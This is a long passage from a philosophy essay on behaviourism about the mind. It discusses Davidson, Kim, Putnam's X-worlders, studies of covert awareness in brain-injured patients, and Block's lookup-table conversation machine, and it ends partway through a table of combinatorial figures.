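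If mental states are like diseases, two people could have the same symptoms but different conditions, so this view does not imply supervenient behaviourism. Quine therefore seems to have been more of a behaviourist about meaning than about states like anxiety. He had already treated the two differently in *Word and Object*, where he identified pain and anger with states of the body and thought it made no real difference whether we call this explaining mental states or eliminating them. Belief is harder to classify, because to say what someone believes we have to put it into a sentence, which brings back the problem of translation.

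Quine could identify mental states with bodily states without translating mental terms. Suppose that whenever a person thinks about Vienna, her body is in some state. We can call that state "the bodily state that accompanies her thinking about Vienna", and then say that her thinking about Vienna *is* that state. This is very easy, perhaps too easy, since we learn nothing about her body from it. Quine doubted that any single mechanism is present whenever somebody thinks about Vienna, and only then. He accepted that mental terms group physical events in ways that no physical description would, and he described his position with Davidson's term "anomalous monism".

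### Davidson's anomalous monism

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson started from three claims that appear to conflict. The first is that mental events cause physical events and physical events cause mental ones, as when the sight of dark clouds leads Anna to expect rain and her expectation leads her to pick up an umbrella. The second is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law, one with no exceptions, covers the two. The third is that no strict law connects events described in mental terms with events described in physical terms. The first two claims seem to require a strict law about Anna's expectation and the movement of her arm, but the third rules out such a law.

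Davidson's solution was that a law covers events only under certain descriptions. If a strict law connects Anna's expectation of rain with the movement of her arm, that law is not stated in terms of expectations, so her expectation must also have a physical description. Any event with a physical description is a physical event, so her expectation is a physical event. It doesn't follow that expecting rain is always the same *kind* of physical event. Davidson called this view monism because it holds that all events are physical, and anomalous because it holds that no strict laws govern events under their mental descriptions.

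Davidson denied that there are such laws because we have to make reasonable sense of people when we say what they believe. Suppose a scientist claims that people believe it is raining if and only if their brains are in state N. Ben's brain is in state N, but he says that the sky is clear, hangs out his washing and leaves his umbrella at home. To save the law, we would have to say that he believes it is raining, although this would make nonsense of everything else he says and does. Davidson thought we would give up the law, because making sense of the whole person is part of attributing beliefs, and physics has no comparable requirement. The argument shows that we would give up the law if we met someone like Ben. Whether it shows that we could ever meet him is less clear, since if the law were true, nobody would be in state N and behave like that.

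Davidson agreed with Quine that mental talk is irreducible, and he traced this partly to the indeterminacy of translation. But he held that such talk still describes real events. "Anna expects rain," for example, is true because of an event that physicists could in principle describe in physical terms.

He also held that the mental supervenes on the physical, but denied that this makes mental terms reducible to physical ones. Kim (1982), in *Psychophysical Supervenience*, gave a precedent from ethics. Many moral philosophers have thought that if St Francis was a good man, anyone exactly like him in character must be good too. G. E. Moore held a view of this kind but also argued that nobody can define "good" in terms of natural qualities.

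### Kim's reply

Kim came to think that this combination is unstable. In the 1982 paper he discussed the common argument that no law can link pain with a single physical state, because pain might go with state P in human beings and a different state Q in molluscs. He pointed out that the argument depends on there being a law for each species. Unless human beings are in pain exactly when they are in state P, it is hard to see in what sense P realises pain in them. This suggests that we could describe the physical side of pain with a list: P in a human being, or Q in a mollusc, and so on.

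In "Concepts of Supervenience" (1984), Kim argued that strong supervenience, which compares individuals across all possible worlds, guarantees such a list for every mental property. Take any possible creature that is in pain, and let P₁ be its complete physical description, covering every physical property it has and every one it lacks. By supervenience, any possible creature that fits P₁ is also in pain. Do the same for every other possible creature in pain, to get P₂, P₃ and so on. Then:

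Necessarily, x is in pain ↔ x is P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or …

Anything that fits a description on the list is in pain, because of supervenience, and anything in pain fits a description on the list, because the list includes every possible creature in pain. The whole right-hand side therefore describes a physical property that necessarily belongs to all and only the creatures in pain, which makes it *necessarily coextensive* with the property of being in pain. Kim argued that if Davidson accepts strong supervenience, he must accept necessary connections between mental and physical properties after all.

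Davidson could reply that he meant a weaker form of supervenience. Kim noted that even his own 1982 definition had turned out to be the weaker of two, and Davidson's later explanation of supervenience seems closer to that one. If the comparison holds only within each world, the argument fails, but physical facts then settle mental facts much less firmly than most physicalists want.

One can also doubt that the list describes a real property. Kim assumed that joining properties with "or" always yields another property, however many we join and however little they have in common. Even if it does, properties that necessarily belong to the same things may not be identical. A polygon has three sides if and only if it has three angles, but these are arguably different properties. Davidson's point concerned laws that scientists could state and support with evidence, and nobody could do either with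 an infinite list. So Kim's argument probably leaves Davidson's claim about vocabularies intact, though it does make it harder to argue from the independence of the vocabularies to the independence of the properties.

### The same argument for behaviourists

A supervenient behaviourist can use Kim's argument to produce a list of the same kind, with behavioural profiles in place of physical descriptions. A small example shows how quickly the list grows. Creatures with only three relevant dispositions (to wince when injured, to complain when asked, and to guard the injured place) have eight possible profiles. If the creatures in pain are those that guard the place and also wince, complain or do both, then three profiles go with pain, and anyone could learn the short description that covers them.

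With 300 such dispositions there would be 2³⁰⁰ profiles, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the ones that go with pain might have no short description in common. People have far more than 300, since there is no limit to the number of questions a person is disposed to answer one way or another. No speaker could recognise a list of the pain profiles as a translation of "pain", although the list would describe a behavioural property shared by all possible creatures in pain and no others.

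If supervenient behaviourism is true, we should expect translations to keep failing in the way Chisholm and Davidson described, because every definition short enough to write down will leave out some profiles and wrongly include others. We should also expect them to fail if mental facts are not behavioural at all, so the failures do not help us choose between the two views.

The argument assumes that each possible creature either has the mental property or lacks it. If Quine is right about translation, this is doubtful for many beliefs. When two translation manuals attribute different beliefs to the same speaker and nothing makes either one the correct manual, there is no fact about whether her profile belongs on the list.

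Some mental states also depend on more than the creature that has them. Kim remembers being under fire from a jet fighter in a war. An exact replica of him, made this morning, would tell the same story and have the same nightmares, but it would not remember the attack, because it was not there. For this reason Kim claimed supervenience only for internal states, which imply nothing about other times or other things, and a behaviourist needs a similar restriction. The replica does *seem* to remember, and Kim thought this explains its behaviour as well as a real memory would.

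Above all, the behaviourist needs a reason to believe that mental facts supervene on behavioural ones. Kim's 1982 paper has an argument that could supply one, although he meant it to support supervenience on the physical. He and his replica have the same physical structure, so they respond to the same stimuli in the same ways. Functionalists take psychological states to be the inner states we posit to explain such patterns of response. If we posit certain states to explain Kim's responses, consistency requires us to posit the same ones in his replica. The physical likeness matters only because it guarantees the same pattern of responses. The Newcomers also have that pattern, so if the argument works for the replica, it seems to work for them and for every other behavioural duplicate of a human being.

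The weak step is the appeal to consistency. The same pattern may have different explanations in two creatures if we know that they work differently inside, but this can't happen with an exact replica. Kim also hesitated to accept the functionalist premise for every psychological state. He thought the argument did not apply to conscious experiences such as visual images and raw feelings, so it does not rule out two creatures responding alike to every injury when only one is in pain.

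## Pain that is never shown: Putnam's X-worlders

Kim's argument allows for two creatures that respond alike to every injury although only one of them is in pain. Putnam had already told the best-known story about hidden pain in *Brains and Behaviour*, which he read to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 27 December 1961. He said he had come to bury logical behaviourism. His story seriously damages the behaviourist claim about words, but its effect on the claim about facts depends on a comparison he did not make.

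### Entailment without translation

Putnam traced logical behaviourism to a success in mathematics. Whitehead and Russell had identified numbers with sets (the number one, for example, with the set of all one-membered sets), so statements about numbers became statements about sets. The Vienna positivists hoped to treat mental events likewise, as "logical constructions" out of actual and possible behaviour. But nobody had produced any such reduction for mental events, though logicians had worked out the one for numbers in detail.

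By 1961, Putnam thought, no philosopher still believed in full translation. Many held something weaker, which he summed up in two points:

1. Statements about minds entail statements about behaviour. The entailments follow from what mental words mean, though less obviously than "unmarried" follows from "bachelor".
2. The entailments may not add up to a translation, but only for superficial reasons, such as the greater ambiguity of mental words.

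Someone who accepts these points does not need a list like Hempel's. She might say only that people in pain normally wince or groan, and that anyone who denies this does not understand the word "pain". Putnam found both points fairly explicit in P. F. Strawson's *Individuals*, although Strawson had since told him that he no longer accepted the first.

### Polio

Putnam compared "pain" with the names of diseases. Doctors used to recognise polio by its symptoms. After researchers discovered the virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms but not the virus had never had polio.

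Putnam concluded that "polio" had always meant something like "the disease that is normally responsible for these symptoms". He thought that if its meaning had changed from a set of symptoms to an infection, plainly sensible things that doctors said before the change would have been mistakes. A doctor who said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" would have been wrong, because some of the cases that then counted as polio had another cause. A doctor who said that a patient with every textbook symptom might not have polio would have contradicted himself.

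A definition of this kind mentions symptoms, and may even guarantee that people with the disease normally have some of them. But it does not reduce statements about the disease to statements about symptoms, because "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects". Similarly, we can explain "pain" as the feeling that people normally express by wincing or saying "ouch". If we explain the word this way, some people in pain must at some time have winced. Putnam pointed out that this is a condition for talking about pain as we do, not for there being any pain.

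Putnam admitted that his comparison of pain to polio is imperfect, because a person can have severe polio, but not severe pain, without knowing it. A behaviourist might try to explain this difference by saying that a sincere report of pain from someone who knows English guarantees that he is in pain. Putnam replied that sincerity is not behaviour. He preferred the simpler explanation that any state a person can't tell apart from being in pain *is* being in pain, which is why she can hallucinate a pink elephant but not a pain.

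### The super-spartans

If pain is a cause of behaviour, it should be able to occur without its usual effects. Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" whose adults have trained themselves for years, on ideological grounds, to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They do not scream, sweat or clench their fists. They will admit to being in agony, but in a pleasant voice. They dislike pain as much as we do, and they say that hiding it takes a great effort of will.

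*Some objections to behaviorism*, a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, lists three facts about the super-spartans that a behaviourist can still appeal to: they talk about their pain, their young children presumably cry, and their pains have the usual causes. Putnam removed all three in his example of the X-worlders.

Putnam first supposed that, after millions of years, super-spartans are born fully educated. They can already speak, know the multiplication table, hold political opinions and share the adults' view that one should not show pain, so nobody in the community has an untrained pain response any more. A behaviourist who therefore denies that they can feel pain faces a problem if we talk one adult out of the ideology. He begins to wince like anyone else, and he tells us that his pains are no worse than they used to be. The behaviourist would have to say that this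 man has made it proper to attribute pain to his whole species, and that it would have been improper if he had never lived. Putnam found this absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

Different causes of pain are easier to imagine. Putnam described a species that feels pain only in a magnetic field, though the field does them no detectable harm. If they also became super-spartans, their pains would lack the normal causes, and the only normal effect left would be what they said about them.

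### The X-world

Putnam finally removes even verbal reports of pain. He imagines an X-world inhabited by "super-super-spartans", who have hidden their pain for so long that they will not even talk about it. They pretend not to know the word "pain" or what it refers to. An X-worlder may still think to himself that the pain is intolerable, that he will scream if it lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family.

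If this story contains no hidden contradiction, both points of the weakened behaviourism are false. Pain leads to behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and ideals, so Putnam concluded that "X has a pain" entails nothing about behaviour, even with "normally" or "probably" added. Chisholm and Geach had shown that defining a mental word in behavioural terms requires other mental words. Putnam went further and denied that the meaning of "pain" guarantees any behaviour, however carefully qualified.

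### Reading the X-worlders' thoughts

Putnam expected behaviourists to answer that the story is untestable, since nobody could distinguish X-worlders from people who really do not know what pain is. He replied that nobody could distinguish them *by their overt behaviour*, but one could examine their brains.

Suppose that a certain electrical spike appears in human brains whenever people are in pain, and that it also appears in X-worlders. A behaviourist can object that we have checked this correlation only in ordinary human beings. Putnam accepted the objection and imagined better evidence. Scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains, and a simple code turns them into English sentences that match people's silent thoughts. The same code turns the X-worlders' V-waves into sentences about unbearable pain. Almost anything might cause a spike, but coherent English does not come about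 by chance. We similarly accept that there is cadmium in the sun because of lines in the spectrum of sunlight, although nobody has checked on the sun itself that heated cadmium produces those lines.

Putnam described evidence that would convince him the X-worlders feel no pain, to answer a behaviourist who might accuse him of redefining "pain" as whatever goes with a certain brain state. Scientists might detect and decode a second kind of wave, "W-waves", which only X-worlders emit. The W-waves might reveal that the X-worlders feel no pain, are only pretending to hide it, and are gleeful at fooling the Earthlings, who think that the V-waves reveal the X-worlders' thoughts. We would then doubt that an X-worlder's brain state shows what the same state shows in us. The only principle Putnam regarded as beyond revision was that a creature in the same state, *in all relevant respects*, as a human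 being in pain is also in pain.

This is a good answer to anyone who still thinks untestable claims are meaningless, but it doesn't settle which respects are relevant. A behaviourist can accept the principle and say that the relevant respects are dispositions to behave, and that V-waves are useful evidence of them.

### A duplicate without the pain

Supervenient behaviourism holds that if one person is in pain, anyone with exactly the same behavioural dispositions is also in pain. It therefore allows for people who are in pain but don't groan. A counterexample would need two people with exactly the same dispositions, only one of whom is in pain.

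Two X-worlders, Ilse and Marta, have each badly burnt a hand. Ilse is in agony, but Marta feels no pain because she was born without the nerves that carry it. Both bandage their burns and go on chatting pleasantly.

Ilse and Marta behave alike, but their dispositions still differ. If a visitor spent an evening persuading them both that there is no shame in showing pain, Ilse would scream and Marta, who is not in pain, would not. Gökel (2017) defends behaviourism in this way in *Behaviorism: Dead or Alive?*, comparing a super-spartan who keeps quiet about pain under social pressure to a fragile glass that survives a blow under water. In normal conditions, the super-spartan would show pain and the glass would break. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* makes the general point that most behaviourists have claimed something weaker than their critics suppose, namely that any difference between two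 states of mind comes with some difference in people's dispositions. Putnam's own details support the reply, since his convert does begin to wince, and his X-worlder thinks he is about to scream. An evening's conversation is also an ordinary circumstance, unlike a probe in the brain. Putnam's story, as he tells it, therefore does not refute supervenient behaviourism.

Gökel is less successful with the opposite case, an actor who behaves exactly like someone in pain but feels nothing because he lacks pain fibres or has taken a drug. Gökel answers that the actor's physical condition is abnormal, so his behaviour is not pain behaviour, and that observers would eventually discover he was not in pain. If they discovered this from something he did, his behaviour did not exactly match that of someone in pain. If they had to look for the missing fibres, then whether he was in pain depended on a fact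 about his insides, which a behaviourist cannot allow.

A defender of Putnam can repair the example by changing Marta. Suppose the burn sets off a mechanism that would make her scream if anyone talked her out of the ideology, and that gives her all of Ilse's other dispositions, but without any feeling. Marta and Ilse now have the same dispositions, but the example no longer depends on the X-world. We could equally compare a man howling in a dentist's chair with a duplicate who howls just as loudly and feels nothing. A behaviourist will say that Marta, with her new mechanism, is in pain, and nothing in Putnam's story shows otherwise.

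Changing Ilse seems more promising. McGinn (2023), in *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism*, suggests that a conscious being might never have moved and might have no disposition to move. Two such beings could refute supervenient behaviourism if, for example, Ilse and Marta were both totally and incurably paralysed and only Ilse were in pain. Neither would do anything in any circumstances. This example needs only a pain that its owner has no way to show, rather than a creature that acts as if it were in pain and feels nothing.

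The behaviourist can reply that Ilse would scream if a surgeon repaired her nerves, just as a glass in packing would break if someone unpacked it. But the surgeon changes what is inside her. A behaviourist who counts what people would do after such an operation will struggle to exclude what Byrne's fingers would do when someone stimulates his brain. McGinn thinks functionalists face a similar difficulty, because a mental state might also fail to have its usual effects on *other mental states*, a condition he calls mental paralysis.

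### Water without H₂O

All these pairs depend on what we can imagine, and we can imagine things that are impossible. In 1700 someone could, without contradicting herself, have imagined water that contained no hydrogen. But if water is H₂O, such water is impossible, and she was imagining some other liquid that looks like water. Saul Kripke convinced many philosophers of this in the 1970s.

An ontological behaviourist can borrow the argument. She can say that pain is a behavioural disposition, although nobody could discover this by thinking about the word "pain". A painless duplicate of a person in pain is therefore conceivable but impossible. This is probably the best defence for someone who has given up on translation, because no failed definition counts against it. It also has respectable precedents. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) separates the question of whether pains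 are brain states from the question of how to analyse the concept of pain. Speaks (2006) explains in *Putnam on identity theory* that Putnam agreed with Smart that one can coherently identify pains with brain states, as scientists do in other theoretical identifications. If that is coherent for brain states, it should be coherent for dispositions.

Putnam's remark about pink elephants weakens the comparison with water. We could say that the person in 1700 had imagined something that only seemed to be water, but this reply isn't available for Ilse's pain, because whatever seems like pain to her is pain. Kripke used a similar argument against identifying pains with brain states, so behaviourists are no worse off here than identity theorists.

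The defence creates a problem only for behaviourists. They have left it to scientists to discover what pain is, and the example of polio suggests that scientists would look for whatever normally produces the wincing and groaning, as chemists looked for the structure that explains what water does. If they find it, pain will turn out to be an internal condition, and a creature with all the outward signs but without the condition will not be in pain, just as some patients with all the symptoms of polio did not have it.

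Some words don't work like "polio". Arsenic and cyanide harm people by different routes, but nobody wonders which of them is *really* poisonous, since being poisonous is just being disposed to harm whoever swallows it. A behaviourist could say that pain, too, is just a disposition, in this case to behave in certain ways. But we know that being poisonous is a disposition because we know what "poisonous" means. If the behaviourist's reason for saying the same about pain is what "pain" means, this is again a claim about meaning, and the X-worlders count against it.

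Biologists might find that creatures that behave as if they were in pain have nothing in common inside. That would be a reason not to identify pain with any one physical condition, but it would not be enough to show that pain is behavioural. Putnam had already suggested an alternative in a note to *Brains and Behaviour*, where he proposed that states such as pain and preference belong to a system's functional organisation. Creatures made of carbon or silicon, and perhaps even a disembodied mind, could have the same organisation, and that organisation might produce almost any overt behaviour, depending on the circumstances.

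### Brad's jealousy

The comparison with polio assumes that pains cause behaviour. In *Behaviourism, analytic*, Braddon-Mitchell (1998) describes Brad, who flies into a jealous rage at the slightest provocation. We might suppose that he does so because he is jealous, and not because he is rehearsing for a play. But if his jealousy just is his tendency to behave like this, it cannot cause the pattern, since nothing causes itself. Braddon-Mitchell considers this the most telling objection to analytical behaviourism, and it applies equally to the claim about facts.

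Some behaviourists deny that mental states are causes. Gökel, following the philosopher Keith Campbell, explains that they think mind and behaviour are too closely connected for one to cause the other. On this view, writing a poem is itself mental activity, rather than an effect of it. This is plausible for writing a poem but much less plausible for screaming.

A behaviourist can also distinguish the tendency from its displays. Brad's tendency to slam doors does not cause itself, but it may help to cause this slam, just as Place thought a glass's brittleness helps to cause its breaking. This seems a fair reply to the argument as Braddon-Mitchell states it, but it does not explain why Brad has the tendency, which is what we thought we were explaining when we called him jealous.

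The most ambitious answer identifies the disposition with its causal basis. If the fragility of a glass is its molecular structure, Brad's jealousy could be the condition of his brain that makes him slam doors. His jealousy would then be both a disposition and a cause of his behaviour. Owens (2014) rejects this identification, arguing that when we ascribe a disposition we do not, and cannot, pick out a particular internal state. Ascribing a disposition to Brad would be saying what he tends to do, without referring to anything in his head.

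Even if the identification is correct, it does not keep mental facts behavioural. The Newcomers' behavioural dispositions have different causal bases from ours. If jealousy is the condition found in Brad's brain, no Newcomer is ever jealous, even if he behaves exactly as a jealous person would, and supervenient behaviourism is false. If jealousy is the property of having some condition that produces jealous behaviour, the Newcomers can be jealous. But the condition of Brad's brain moves his arm, not the property he shares with the Newcomers. So a behaviourist can say that jealousy is the inner cause, or that every behavioural duplicate must have it, but apparently not both.

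### The Weather Watchers

Ilse might still seem to have dispositions to act that her paralysis hides. Galen Strawson imagined creatures, the Weather Watchers, that never had any such dispositions. They are rooted to the ground and keenly interested in the weather. They have sensations, thoughts and hopes, but they are by nature incapable of doing anything. If one hopes for rain and its neighbour hopes for sun, they differ mentally but not in their behavioural dispositions, since neither has any.

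In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks Strawson's story succeeds in its main aim of showing that wanting something is not a disposition to act. But he finds little argument for Strawson's further claim that wanting has a closer, constitutive connection with pleasure and displeasure. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson also takes the main candidates for mental phenomena to be "in the head". A behaviourist disputes this, and will object that Strawson has described plants and merely asserted that they have hopes.

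For sensations, this answer is hard to accept. We can easily suppose that a creature with no muscles could still feel cold, and if Strawson is right about wanting, the watcher that hopes for rain will at least be pleased when the first drops fall. Beliefs are more difficult. Suppose that one watcher believes it rained last Tuesday and another believes it did not. No particular feeling need go with either belief. The first watcher may silently say something to itself, but then we have to explain what makes those words mean that it rained on Tuesday. One could answer that they come from a memory of seeing the rain, but that is a fact about causes, not behaviour, and a behaviourist would deny that it is enough. This disagreement fits Byrne's remark that such stories will be less convincing for beliefs and desires than for pain.

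A behaviourist who therefore gives up the behavioural account of sensations but keeps it for beliefs cannot keep it for all beliefs. Ilse believes that she is in agony, and Marta believes that she is not. Putnam held that nobody can have a severe pain without knowing it, so duplicates who differ in severe pain also differ in what they believe. The difference extends beyond beliefs about themselves, since Ilse can infer that at least one X-worlder is suffering, while Marta may have no reason to think so.

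### Commands followed only in the scanner

Doctors have met patients who resemble the paralysed Ilse in some respects. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state, awake but apparently unaware, five months after a severe brain injury. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues put her in a scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced brain activity similar to that of healthy volunteers, although she did not move in response. Neurologists now call this condition cognitive motor dissociation.

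Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for this dissociation in 353 adults with brain injuries, using data that six centres in several countries collected between 2006 and 2023. Trained staff tested each patient at the bedside on a standard scale. Within a week of that test, researchers recorded the patient's brain activity while asking them to perform a task, such as imagining opening and closing a hand. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow, electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity at the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded in the recordings.

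| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Responded in fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, not following commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, following commands or speaking intelligibly | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

A positive result seems to be good evidence, because the patient has to keep up the task for minutes and the researchers designed the analysis to avoid false alarms. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes these patients from others whose brains process language without any sign of conscious processing, so it claims more than that the word "tennis" triggers brain activity. A negative result means much less, since the recordings missed more than 60 per cent of the patients who visibly followed commands or spoke.

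The figure of 25 per cent is not a reliable estimate for unresponsive patients in general. The patients were a convenience sample, and those with long-standing injuries had all survived long enough to reach a specialised centre. The centres used different tasks and analyses, and their rates ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. The two methods agreed hardly more often than chance. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, writes that up to one in four patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, the newer name for the vegetative state, may show such activity. In Bodien and colleagues' data, the proportion among patients in a coma or vegetative state is one in five. The one-in-four figure also includes patients who already showed some awareness, for instance by following things with their eyes.

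A behaviourist has some excuse for counting imagining tennis on request as behaviour. It is something the patient does, and Ryle, who counted silent argument among the things people do, would presumably have included it. Byrne defines physical behaviour as a change in a creature's body, and a rush of blood to part of the brain is such a change. The scanner also differs from Byrne's probe, because it only records what happens after somebody speaks to the patient. By the same reasoning, the behaviourist could count Putnam's V-waves as behaviour, and say that an X-worlder in pain behaves differently from one who is not.

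But if brain activity counts as behaviour, the Newcomers do not behave as we do, because they have nothing like our brains and a request to imagine tennis would produce quite different activity inside them. The Leader's speech relied on a likeness that anyone could observe from the outside. It seems better to say that these patients follow the command without behaving, in the behaviourist's sense, and that the recordings are evidence of what they are thinking.

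This does not make them counterexamples to supervenient behaviourism, because their dispositions may be hidden rather than absent. Hawkins mentions a patient diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness who responded in a scanner and then showed signs of minimal consciousness when doctors did a more rigorous bedside examination. She also describes a woman who failed a test of this kind but said after recovering that she had understood the task and tried to do it. A behaviourist can say that the woman was disposed all along to report her efforts if she recovered. But recovery involved a change inside her head, much like the surgeon's repair of Ilse's nerves, and she would still have tried to do the task even if she had died before recovering.

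## A machine that answers from a list: Block's argument

Putnam's X-worlders and the patients in the scanner have feelings or thoughts that they do not show. These cases count mainly against the claim that having a mind *requires* certain behavioural dispositions. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described the opposite case, a machine that would converse as well as a person although it had no mind. The machine would say whatever a believer says without believing anything, so his example also threatens the behaviourist account of belief, which Putnam's example left largely intact.

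Block uses "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He takes "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, as even a dull person does.

### From Turing's test to a capacity

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Many later readers treated the game as a definition by which a machine is intelligent if and only if it passes.

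Block improved this definition before attacking it, because as it stands it makes thought depend on how easily people are fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A sharper judge might make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore left out the judge and let behaviourists assume they can define a "sensible" reply without using mental words. This is a large concession, since Chisholm and Davidson had given good reasons to doubt that anyone can.

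He also replaced the *disposition* to reply sensibly with the *capacity* to do so. Unlike a disposition, a capacity depends on what something would do if its internal condition were right, for instance if it were not paralysed and had a reason to answer. Intelligence then becomes the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block argued that this definition avoids the standard objections to behaviourism.

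| Older objection | Why it misses the refined definition |
|---|---|
| What people do depends on their other mental states (Chisholm and Geach) | Someone who wants to seem stupid still has the capacity, and no combination of mental states without intelligence seems able to produce it |
| People can hide a mental state or pretend to have one (Putnam) | Someone who feigns stupidity still has the capacity, and it seems that nobody could feign intelligence perfectly without being intelligent |
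| Paralysed people can think | They have the capacity but cannot use it |

Strict behaviourists may not want a definition that refers to internal conditions. Block replied that this objection only helped his case, because he meant to show that even such a generous definition fails.

### The list

Two people typing for an hour could have only a finite number of conversations, because there are only so many words and people can type only so fast. Block imagines a large and clever team of programmers who write down every such conversation in which everything the second person types is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

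The machine stores this list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line. It continues this way until the hour is up.

In another version, the programmers store a tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point in the conversation. If the judge spoke only twice, choosing from three remarks each time, the tree would need 3 + 9 = 12 replies. If she spoke thirty times, choosing from a thousand remarks each time, it would need about 10⁹⁰ replies.

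Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". It only compares strings of letters and copies one out. If it produces a good pun, a programmer thought of it before the judge typed anything.

### An argument without translations

Block's argument has three premises:

1. There could be a machine that has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything and that finds every reply on a list.
2. Such a machine would have no thought or reason.
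3. If intelligence were nothing over and above the capacity to reply sensibly, everything that could have this capacity would be intelligent.

Therefore, intelligence is something over and above the capacity to reply sensibly.

Block's argument is about what intelligence is, and none of its premises concerns what "intelligent" means or whether anyone can translate it. It therefore rules out a view that Chisholm's argument leaves open, that beliefs are behavioural dispositions even though no translation exists. Block noted that one can refute behaviourism "quite independently" of whether its analyses are supposed to be true by definition.

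To refute supervenient behaviourism, Block needs the machine to match a particular thinker. He admits that a list of merely sensible conversations might not match any real person. But the programmers could use a complete theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology to work out exactly what she would type at every point. She and the machine would then have the same dispositions to type, although only she would have beliefs.

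The machine and Aunt Bertha would still differ after an hour, when the machine's list runs out and she can keep typing. Block answers that the programmers can make the list as long as they like, and Aunt Bertha will not live for ever. One could object that she would go on for ever if she never tired, died or ran out of memory. Block replies that to say what would remain of her ability under those conditions, we have to distinguish her memory from her motives and her understanding of language, and a behaviourist cannot rely on those distinctions.

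The best behaviourist defence in the case of pain was that a painless duplicate is conceivable but impossible. That defence is less useful here. We stipulated that Marta felt nothing, whereas Block describes a mechanism and asks whether it would think. The idea of a very long list contains no contradiction, so the behaviourist has to claim that a machine that works from one would have thoughts.

That is hard to believe, and an example suggests why. If we ask Aunt Bertha whether it is raining and, later, whether we should take an umbrella, her belief that it is raining affects both answers. In the machine, the two answers are separate entries. If a programmer had mistyped one of them, the machine would tell us that it was pouring and that we could leave the umbrella at home, without detecting a conflict. No state of the machine affects both answers as Aunt Bertha's belief does. This is a functionalist's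 reason for denying that the machine has beliefs. A behaviourist will reply that the effect of changing an entry is no more relevant than the effect of putting a probe into a brain, but she then has to accept that an enormous filing system believes it is raining.

Block accepted that thinkers could be unlike us inside. He imagined Martians who contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He would presumably say the same about the Newcomers, unless they turned out to answer from a list.

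### Whose intelligence is it?

A behaviourist can reply that the conversation is evidence of the intelligence of the people who compiled the list, just as a funny letter is evidence of its writer's wit. On this view the machine only delivers replies that its programmers wrote earlier, so it does not show that anyone could behave intelligently without thinking.

Block agreed that the programmers deserve the credit. He compared the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant until we learn his method. But he thought that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us.

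The comparison with a letter or a two-way radio is also inexact. A radio has no capacity to reply on its own, because the person at the other end has to hear the question before she can answer it. The programmers never hear the judge's questions, and the machine would still reply if they had all died before the judge asked anything.

Block pointed out in a note that the same machine might come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. It would reply in exactly the same way, but nobody else's intelligence would explain its replies. He concluded that the machine lacks intelligence because its processing is so elementary, not because it repeats what other people thought of.

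Even without the accident, the reply does not really help a behaviourist. It distinguishes Aunt Bertha from the machine by where their answers came from. That is a fact about the past or about inner workings, and two things with identical dispositions may differ in both.

### From conversation to all behaviour

A behaviourist might object that a machine that only types does not duplicate all of anyone's behaviour, since real thinkers also catch buses and duck when someone throws a ball. Block extended the argument by treating sights and sounds as he had treated sentences. Suppose a creature's eyes send its brain a series of pictures, each a grid of a million black or white cells. There are 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10³⁰¹'⁰⁰⁰, and the creature can receive only a finite number of possible sequences of them in any limited time. Programmers could in principle list these sequences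 and store a movement for each. Having eyes like this would not prevent a creature from thinking. Block also believed that human sensory input could pass through a similar filter, if it was fine enough, without affecting what people think or do.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described such a body in *Sense and Content* (1983). It looks human, but a computer on Mars controls it by radio. The computer's stored programme specifies how a typical human being with a given past would respond to any given stimulation. The body therefore behaves in every situation as a person would, although nothing in the body or the computer works out what to do.

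The computer controlling the body does not have to be on Mars. If engineers put it inside the skull, the body would make the same movements for the same reasons. This answers the possible objection that the movements are not the body's own behaviour because something on Mars causes them, as when somebody else lifts a person's arm. Byrne notes in his MIT OpenCourseWare handout that a version of Block's machine that acts as well as talks would work equally well against supervenient behaviourism.

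### A list larger than the universe

Nobody could build Block's machine. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 20,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁰⁰, possible strings of 1,000 words. Most of these are nonsense, but the rest would still be far too many to list.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Strings of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 20,000 | About 10⁴'³⁰⁰ |
| The same, if only the judge's 500 words matter, as in the tree | About 10²'¹⁵⁰ |
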